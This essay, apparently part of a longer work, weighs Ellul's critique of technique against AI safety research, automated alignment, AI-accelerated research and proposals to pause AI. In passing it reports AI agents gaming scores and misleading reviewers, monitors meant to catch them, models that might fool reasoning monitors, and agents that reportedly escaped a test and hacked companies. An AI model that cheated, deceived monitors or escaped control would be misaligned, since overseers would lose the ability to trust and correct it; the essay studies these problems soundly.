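This distinction is a good one, but it weakens Heystee's objection, because he and Bostrom are talking about different things. A city may have lost control of its traffic decades ago, in that nobody chose the jams or knows how to end them, but its police should still stop a lorry whose brakes have failed. Similarly, Bostrom could accept everything Heystee says about society's loss of control over technology and still be right about the danger of losing control of a particular machine.

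People in Ellul's technological society could still change things. Workers shortened their working day, and Austrian voters kept a finished reactor from starting. People can't do such things if a machine has killed them or can block whatever they try, so anyone who shares Ellul's hope of an awakening has an extra reason to worry about Bostrom's scenario. If Heystee is right about the present, that scenario becomes more likely, because companies that can't stop competing will find it hard to hold back a dangerous model until it is safe.

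### Whether superintelligence is a distraction

Ellul told readers to look for the independence of technology in its unplanned growth, not in an "uprising of the robots". Azaïs quotes this remark in *Artificial Intelligence, or the End of Technics* and makes a harsher charge than Heystee. He argues that the story of a machine turning on its makers hides what AI already does to people. Police forces, courts, hospitals and recruiters can use software that turns a person into a set of statistics and acts on the result. Azaïs thinks people are learning to see themselves this way, and he sees the real danger in humans who behave like machines. The story of a machine revolt also makes us feel powerless, because it places our loss of control in the future and makes it seem supernatural.

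Ellul had described a similar effect in older science fiction. Readers meet a terrifying machine in a novel, notice that their own machines look nothing like it, and feel reassured about them. Azaïs accepts that some people who tell the story about AI believe it, including Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who resigned from Google, but he doesn't think their sincerity matters much.

Azaïs may be right about some cases, since a company that has sold a biased hiring program would probably rather talk about the distant future. But he offers no evidence that people who fear extinction care less about unfair hiring, and a story that distracts people can still be true.

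### How a fix can feed the problem

Azaïs also attacks alignment, which he considers a contradiction. He argues that engineers make a system more and more autonomous until they no longer understand it, then impose rules on it, believing they can master it. He thinks the rules mainly serve to make AI normal and legal. This objection becomes stronger than any of Heystee's three when combined with Ellul's idea of self-augmentation, because safety work would then add to what it is meant to restrain.

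Suppose a company finds that its new model sometimes lies. Its engineers write a test for lying and train the model until it passes. The model may have learned only to pass that test, so they write another one and keep it hidden, and they add a program that reads the model's reasoning. Then they have to find out whether the model can fool that program. Every step deals with a real problem. But the company ends up with a more complicated system to maintain and a product that banks and hospitals will now buy. It spends the revenue on a more powerful model, so the engineers' effort to restrain AI has helped it grow.

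Something like this has already happened. Researchers who worried about safety helped develop a way to train models using people's ratings of the models' answers. OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT, whose success set off a race among the large technology companies.

*Against Coercion* (2026) compares the usual engineering view of alignment to the safety of a lift, which is safe because of how engineers built it and not because it follows instructions. The history of lifts fits the Ellulian objection. In the 1850s Elisha Otis showed the public a brake that caught the platform if the rope broke. People came to trust lifts, and developers put up much taller buildings, which needed more lifts, stronger pumps and new ways of fighting fires. The brake helped spread the technology it restrained, but nobody who works high up in those buildings wants it removed.

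*Against Coercion* argues that the comparison fails for advanced AI because the model has to interpret its safety rules itself and weigh them against everything else it is doing. Otis's brake worked whatever state the lift was in. AI safety engineers are in a worse position than he was because they have to rely partly on the system they are trying to restrain.

A fix could also work perfectly and serve a bad purpose. Nolen Gertz, a philosopher writing in Commonweal in 2023, says that people who ask whether we can align AI with human values ignore that those values gave rise to AI. A student who sees an essay as a step towards a degree, and the degree as a step towards a salary, will be delighted with a program that writes essays. It does exactly what he wants, and he never learns to write. Engineers can't solve that by making the program more obedient, but a disobedient program wouldn't teach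 him to write either. The problem is therefore a reason to do other things as well as alignment.

### AI agents that repair AI models

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could do some of this safety work. Two of the three are at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and most of their agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. They asked the agents to reduce ten common failures in small open models, including deception, power seeking, social bias and the leaking of private information. This list blurs Azaïs's contrast between present harm and imaginary danger, because it includes both social bias, which can hurt people today, and power seeking, which Bostrom fears. Azaïs could answer that a less biased hiring program still reduces applicants to data.

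Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read the research literature, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour and submit it for scoring. It could also see what the other agents had tried. The best methods reduced all ten failures. Models trained with these methods also did better than the untrained models on a test the researchers had withheld from the agents. The methods mostly held up in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

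Chen and colleagues also paid 28 human safety researchers $150 an hour to propose ideas for seven of the failures. The agents, which cost about $4 an hour, beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the winning agent's method was the best of roughly 150.

This is a useful correction by any ordinary standard, since a model that deceives people less often is a better one. The hidden test gives some assurance that the agents changed how the models behave and didn't just raise their scores.

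Using AI researchers is also an example of self-augmentation, because the human researchers had to build software to watch them. One monitor, a copy of Claude, read each agent's code before the agent could run it. Another compared the code with the agent's description of it, and a third later searched the records for cheating. The third monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer.

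Chen and colleagues worry that a more determined agent could cheat better, and that agents can't work on failures for which nobody has written a test. They also think safety may improve more slowly than capability, because some failures appear only when a model works for days. For each worry they suggest more tools, such as a model that forecasts rare failures, one that predicts which experiments will succeed, and agents trained to be easier to monitor. These proposals are a clear example of what Ellul described, in which people answer the problems created by technique with more technique.

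But Ellul's theory also requires the new problems to be about as bad as the old ones, and in this case they weren't. Most of the cheating was minor, and none of the methods the researchers reported came from it.

The new problem could be worse than the old one when the work is harder to check. In one trial, a Claude model spent about 60 hours training an early version of a slightly more capable Claude model. It brought that version's safety score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. If companies come to rely on models for this work, they will need to know when a good score is wrong. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues argue that companies may not be able to tell, even if no AI sabotages the research. Much of alignment depends on judgments that people find hard to supervise. AI agents could make systematic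 errors in those judgments that neither people nor other agents notice, and the company would then be confident that its next model was safe when it wasn't.

That is the most worrying form of the Ellulian objection, because the fix could do more harm than no fix. A company might keep an obviously unsafe model in the laboratory but release one that only looks safe. Chen and colleagues chose failures that tests can measure, partly to avoid this danger, so we can learn little about the harder work from their success.

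### AI that speeds up AI research

The main evidence on how AI affects the pace of research comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how the team analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models.

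Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling in the pace of progress would mean for the researchers. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes from more computing power and better software, and AI has mostly sped up the improvement of software. If total progress is twice as fast, software progress must have more than doubled. For example, if each used to contribute one unit, the total has gone from two units to four, and software must now supply three of them.

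Better software takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally, tripling output with the same computing power takes nine times as much work, because output grows with the square root of work. Cotra allows for a range of four to nine times. She then raises her guess to about ten, since faster researchers use up the easy discoveries sooner. She calls this very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

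Ellul said that technical progress feeds on itself, and this comes close to measuring that. The process may not slow down soon, either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists among METR's main conclusions that it observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But none of this supports Ellul's further claim that nobody is deciding. Competition narrows the choices of Anthropic's managers, but they still chose to use AI for research and decided how much computing power to give it.

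The assessment also bears on Ellul's claim that the technical system has no feedback. Anthropic let outside reviewers measure its speed. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. This is only a partial form of feedback, because someone still has to act on the findings.

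The public didn't see all the evidence either, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. A politician who wanted to slow or redirect this work would be worse off than the ministers in *The Political Illusion*, because even her own experts couldn't see the redacted evidence.

These results can't show whether correction is keeping up. METR tracked general ability in some of the world's most powerful models, while Chen and colleagues mostly tracked ten failures in very small ones, and the two sets of measurements have no common scale.

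### Whether this is a reason to stop

A safety fix makes things worse overall only if it leads to a lot of extra use. If it halves the harm a model does per use, total harm still falls unless people use the model more than twice as much as they would have without the fix. If it removes 90% of the harm, use would have to grow more than tenfold. That can happen with cheap software, though the extra users presumably get some benefit too. The calculation is much harder for an irrecoverable disaster, because that danger comes less from wider use of today's model than from the more powerful model its profits pay for.

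Ellul's reasoning about the atom implies that if every safety researcher who accepted his theory resigned, other people would continue developing AI, and the world would get much the same technology with fewer safeguards. Perhaps the companies couldn't continue without these researchers, because nobody would buy or permit such unreliable models. But in that case safety researchers have a strong influence over the development of AI, and Ellul was wrong to call technique autonomous. They might then have a good reason to withhold their work, but that reason would depend on an influence the theory says they don't have. Ellul had other grounds for refusing a technique, but they come from his ethics.

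Most safety work probably falls between these extremes. It protects some people and also helps to sell the product, in proportions that vary by project. A researcher who has read Ellul can at least ask what the proportions are. Training that makes a chatbot more pleasant will mostly help to sell it, while a hidden test that could show a model is unfit for release may mostly protect people.

Ellul's theory gives researchers reasons to expect less of technical work on AI safety, but no good reason to stop it. They shouldn't expect to finish, since new models will fail in ways nobody has written a test for. Making AI do what people want also won't settle what people should want from it.

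Azaïs says the only choice left with AI is whether to treat technics as sacred. He doesn't consider how much safety research might help people avoid doing so, since it is difficult to worship a machine after reading a list of the 39 times it cheated on its tasks.

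## Whether Ellul's ethic supports slowing or refusing AI

Ellul's rule of nonpower, that people should choose not to do everything they are able to do, seems to obviously support refusing AI. He died in 1994, so others have had to work out whether it does. Several writers now argue that people are free to refuse AI, though only one of those discussed here clearly starts from Ellul.

### Declining to use it

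In *You Don't Have to Use AI*, the theologian East (2026) says that people keep asking how they should use AI when they should first ask whether they are free not to use it. He thinks they are, and that anyone who dislikes AI or isn't interested in it may leave it alone, perhaps for good. He calls this the Bartleby option, after the clerk in Herman Melville's story who answers his employer's requests with "I would prefer not to".

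East argues against people who say that AI is inevitable. If it is, he says, there is nothing for us to do about it. He borrows an example from C. S. Lewis, whom communists in the 1940s urged to help the revolution because it was bound to come. The argument was bad because someone who is sure a flood is coming has no duty to help it along. East also thinks that the more disruptive a technology seems, the more slowly people should adopt it.

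East gives people permission to refuse AI, but Ellul's nonpower also requires giving up something useful. A novelist who avoids chatbots practises it only if one would have helped her write her book. Bartleby isn't an encouraging model either, because he starves to death in prison and business on Wall Street continues without him.

Ellul didn't demand complete abstinence from technique. Plough's *Jacques Ellul, Prophet of the Tech Age* (2024) quotes his advice to prepare children to "live in technique and at the same time against technique". A doctor who followed it might let software check her X-rays but insist on telling a patient herself that he is dying. Mere Orthodoxy's *Life with the machines* complains that people who recommend total abstinence treat AI as a single technology that does one thing. Ellul would have replied, correctly, that the X-ray software and a chatbot depend on much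 the same chips and companies, but this shared dependence doesn't make them equally bad for the patient.

Chastenet, Ellul's friend and biographer, does start from Ellul. According to Caraco (2026), in *Jacques Ellul : technologie ou liberté ?*, he calls on people to stop treating AI as sacred and to resist claims that it is inevitable. Although Ellul called technique autonomous, he also said in his 1964 foreword that the forces acting on us become inevitable when we give up. On his view, then, anyone who calls AI inevitable is helping to make it so.

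People can stop revering AI and still use it, just as they use dishwashers without revering them. Chastenet's advice removes a bad reason for accepting AI, but a person who wants to refuse it still needs a good reason to do so. Caraco himself thinks Ellul's work lends itself more to individual than to collective action.

Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, also rejects inevitability, but from nearly the opposite premise. She told a Carnegie Council podcast in 2026 that people talk about AI as if it were the weather and they could only decide whether to take an umbrella. She argues that because people build AI, they have options, beginning with not building it. She doesn't appeal to Ellul, who would have disputed her account of who decides. She says that a small group of people deliberately choose what to build, whereas he thought that people in their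 position mostly approve whatever is most efficient. On Dignum's account, campaigners at least know whom to persuade, but if Ellul is right, those people will answer that a competitor would build the technology instead.

### What happened when people asked for a pause

Ellul's sociology implies that calls to stop will be ignored, and Heystee expected people to have only marginal influence over technology's direction. These predictions held for a while. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for six months, and none of the leading laboratories did. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks a pause made little sense then. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, and compares trying to learn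 from them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

By the time he wrote that, in September 2026, he wanted the industry to slow down. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and a group of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and hacked other companies. In July, 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's essay. Karpf agrees that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, but he doesn't want the leading company to decide how fast AI develops.

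In November, Anthropic put off the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better security and alignment first, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives a median postponement of dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the 42 days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The postponement is presumably so short mainly because Anthropic delayed a training run but not its research, so in January it can start with better methods than it had in November.

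Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland thinks this would matter more if the company kept it up, and would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait, the shortest that Amodei wants the law to require, by about four months. Amodei had written in September of gaining "an extra year or two".

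Häggström had already compared Anthropic to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he said that after reading about the 14 days, he should have written 85 instead of 50.

An admirer of Ellul would be partly right to take all this as confirmation, because Anthropic heard the warning, agreed with it and changed very little. But Ellul said people use every technique as soon as it is available, and Anthropic chose to wait, though this put it at some disadvantage. Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

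It is still hard to call this nonpower. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes stopping AI as "both infeasible and undesirable", and he compares the waiting period to a control rod, which engineers put in a reactor so that they can run it. Ellul wanted people to give up power, while Amodei wants to have it a little later and more safely. That is reasonable for someone who expects AI to cure most major diseases, as Amodei does, and Ellul's ethic does not show that this expectation is wrong.

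American voters went further on November 3, when they decided 41 local measures on data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI companies need. They favoured limits in all but one, according to Bonatesta (2026), *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*. They passed five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. In Wilmington, Ohio, they refused four times to rezone residential land for industry. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected a proposal to make developers go through a review.

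Ellul would have found these votes harder to explain than Anthropic's delay. He thought that people learn to want what technique offers, but these people turned it down when they had the chance. The votes may not slow AI much, though. Nine of the 41 measures were non-binding, and opponents presumably forced votes where they expected to win. A company can also build in the next county. And a voter who worries about noise or her electricity bill may have nothing against AI, and may even use it herself. But Ellul fought the development of the Aquitaine coast in much the same way, and he didn't think it was pointless just because developers could go elsewhere.

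### Technologies that people held back

Austria's unused reactor and Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons show that people don't use everything they can build. Other cases help explain when restraint is possible.

In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, in case they created new diseases. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. The next February about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules. Most of the work then resumed. Few laboratories could do these experiments, public agencies funded most of the work, and hardly any companies had money at stake. The biologists also asked for a short delay to settle a fairly definite question. Genetic engineering later became a large industry, so Asilomar is a better precedent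 for Amodei's pacing than for Ellul's nonpower.

When Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated pause in June 2026, it pointed to a different model, the agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them. The agreement needed only two parties, and inspectors could count the missiles and watch soldiers destroy them. Both countries also kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so neither felt defenceless. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of cheating.

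The Amish, a Christian group in the United States, come closest to nonpower, because they give up things that would plainly be useful to them. They do without cars and household electricity, though some of their woodworking shops use sophisticated pneumatic tools, according to Prospect. Church elders discuss what a new technology would do to family, community and spiritual life, and their discussions lead to experiments and compromises. *Why We Need Amistics for AI*, in The New Atlantis, borrows the novelist Neal Stephenson's word for a culture's choices about which technologies to have. The Amish can make such choices because they share a rule of life and live close enough together to notice a neighbour's new car. They also don't have to worry about a better-armed rival, because their country's army uses nearly everything they refuse.

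AI has some of these advantages. Few companies can train the most powerful models, and training them takes enormous data centres that are hard to hide. But a finished model is much easier to copy than a missile, and far more money is at stake than at Asilomar. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says the AI story now accounts for roughly 40% of the stock market.

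The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that governments wouldn't let rivals inspect their advanced computers, and that nobody could force a powerful government to comply. It adds that an effective pause would mean systematic surveillance and control of computing around the world. Ellul had made a similar argument about the police. Surveillance is a serious drawback of enforcing a pause, and it would get worse if ordinary computers became powerful enough to train dangerous models. For now, inspectors could learn a lot by counting the chips in the largest data centres, without reading anybody's files.

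### When one developer stops and another continues

Axios describes the AI companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone may be safer if all of them slow down, but a company that slows down alone risks losing to the others. Lawfare quotes Anthropic making much the same point about itself, that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is".

Whether this is a prisoner's dilemma depends on what the developers want. Suppose two equally capable developers each decide whether to stop. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is for one of them.

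| What the developer does | If the rival stops | If the rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 8 | 1 |
| Continues, and mainly wants to win | 10 | 4 |
| Continues, and mainly fears disaster | 6 | 4 |

A developer who mainly wants to win should continue whatever the rival does, because continuing gets 10 rather than 8 if the rival stops, and 4 rather than 1 if the rival continues. If both do this, they get 4 each when they could have had 8. This is a true prisoner's dilemma. Each would continue even if sure the other was going to stop, so trust won't solve it and somebody has to punish them for continuing.

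A developer who mainly fears disaster would prefer to stop if the rival stops, because stopping is then worth 8 and continuing is worth 6. If the chance that the rival stops is *p*, stopping is worth 8*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average, and continuing is worth 6*p* + 4(1 − *p*), so stopping is better whenever *p* is above 0.6. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Good evidence that the rival will stop is enough for the developer to stop without a threat of punishment, and inspectors could provide that evidence.

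The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* seem to be in an assurance game, but their employers may not be. Karpf points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while it led the race, and investors tend to prefer companies that win.

By Amodei's own figures, a company that stopped alone would cause little delay, because any American rivals only a few months behind would soon reach the same point. If all the American companies stopped, Chinese developers would usually catch up within 6 to 12 months.

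These figures assume that nobody reacts to the example a company sets by stopping. In the LessWrong discussion *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, one commenter argues that AI companies can send strong political signals, so they can't claim that stopping would only change who is in front. Amodei's own "race to the top" strategy supports this, since he says other companies copy Anthropic's responsible practices because they want to hire the same people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. If Anthropic's example influences others this much, stopping should have some influence too. Amodei could answer that the example works best when the company is ahead, and that stopping would give up the lead, so Anthropic could use this influence only once.

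Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume, but as slowly as it could without losing. This restraint differs from Ellul's nonpower because it depends on what China does.

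Ellul would have asked first whether it was right to build an AI system, rather than starting from a table of scores, and a rival's willingness to build it has no bearing on that question. This is a good answer to an engineer who says "someone else will do it" to avoid thinking about what she is doing. It is less satisfactory for everyone else, because if a careful developer stops as an act of faith and a careless one takes the lead, the rest of us may be in more danger without having agreed to the risk.

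### Acting when the odds are bad

Ellul thought that faithful people shouldn't wait for good odds before they act. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reached a similar position without appealing to God. On April 1, 2022, he announced in a post that the institute's new strategy was "death with dignity". Although the title was partly a joke, he seriously thought that advanced AI would very probably kill everyone, and he suggested that people should aim to help humanity die with more dignity. The comparison with Ellul is my own.

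In a passage that *Pascal Cuts Both Ways* quotes, Yudkowsky measures dignity by humanity's log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and each doubling of the odds adds one bit of dignity. Raising the chance from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 very nearly doubles the odds, so it adds about one bit. Raising it from 50% to 67% also adds one bit, though it would save about 167 times as many lives on average. The scale keeps people who face terrible odds from dismissing their own work as negligible.

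Ellul and Yudkowsky both expected disaster, told people to work anyway, and distrusted comfort. Yudkowsky warned that people who assume some convenient miracle will save them stop living in the real world, where they might have noticed a real opportunity. He also thought it was more dignified for people to make a heroic effort to produce a warning that might have worked, and fail because of a technical detail, than for nobody to try, a view Ellul would have liked.

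But Yudkowsky still cared about results, however small, and Ellul said that results shouldn't be our reason for acting. Ellul would probably have been appalled to see anyone measure dignity in bits. Suppose an engineer at an AI company believes that its work is wrong. If she resigns, the company will replace her within a week, but if she stays, she can slightly improve a safety test. On Yudkowsky's measure, she should stay if the better test does more good than her work on the product does harm. Ellul's ethic would let her leave even if her leaving changed nothing. Yudkowsky's measure is the better guide for choosing between two safety projects, but it is less help in deciding whether there is anything she should refuse to do whatever the odds.

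The phrase itself put some readers off. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts Yudkowsky's pessimism and his aim for the sake of argument, but finds his framing demotivating. In card games, your outs are the cards that could still win you the game. Playing to them means acting on *espoir*, the ordinary hope that Ellul attacked, though it seems a good thing for an AI safety researcher to have.

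### What an unbeliever can keep

Readers who don't share Ellul's faith can still have a reason to refuse work that somebody else will do anyway. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist, George, who badly needs a job and hears of one in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he turns the job down, it will go to another chemist who will pursue the research with more enthusiasm. Someone who counts only consequences will tell George to take it. Williams thought this advice ignored George's integrity, because each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves.

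An unbeliever can't share Ellul's hope that God would make use of an act that looked useless, or his trust that God would save everyone in the end. Without those beliefs, if one chemist refuses and a keener one develops a worse weapon, nothing makes up for it. So an unbeliever has to consider the odds more carefully than Ellul did, especially when other people will suffer the consequences of a refusal.

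Most people would lose little by refusing. Someone who writes his own letters instead of asking a chatbot risks only his time, and he can follow East or Ellul without weighing the consequences. An engineer who resigns gives up her salary, and in most jobs her replacement will do much the same work. A company that stops alone could let a more reckless one take the lead, so its directors ought to think hard about which competitors are behind them. They could still decide to stop if they thought the next model had a real chance of killing everyone, because the risk that a rival might build such a model is a poor reason to build it first.

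An unbeliever can also keep Ellul's rule against calling an action useless in advance, because people are bad at predicting the results of their actions. The 2023 letter looked like a complete failure, but three years later Dario Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, was asking the whole industry to slow down. He says that faster progress and the escaped agents changed his mind, and he doesn't credit the letter. It may have been useless, but nobody who signed it could have known that at the time.
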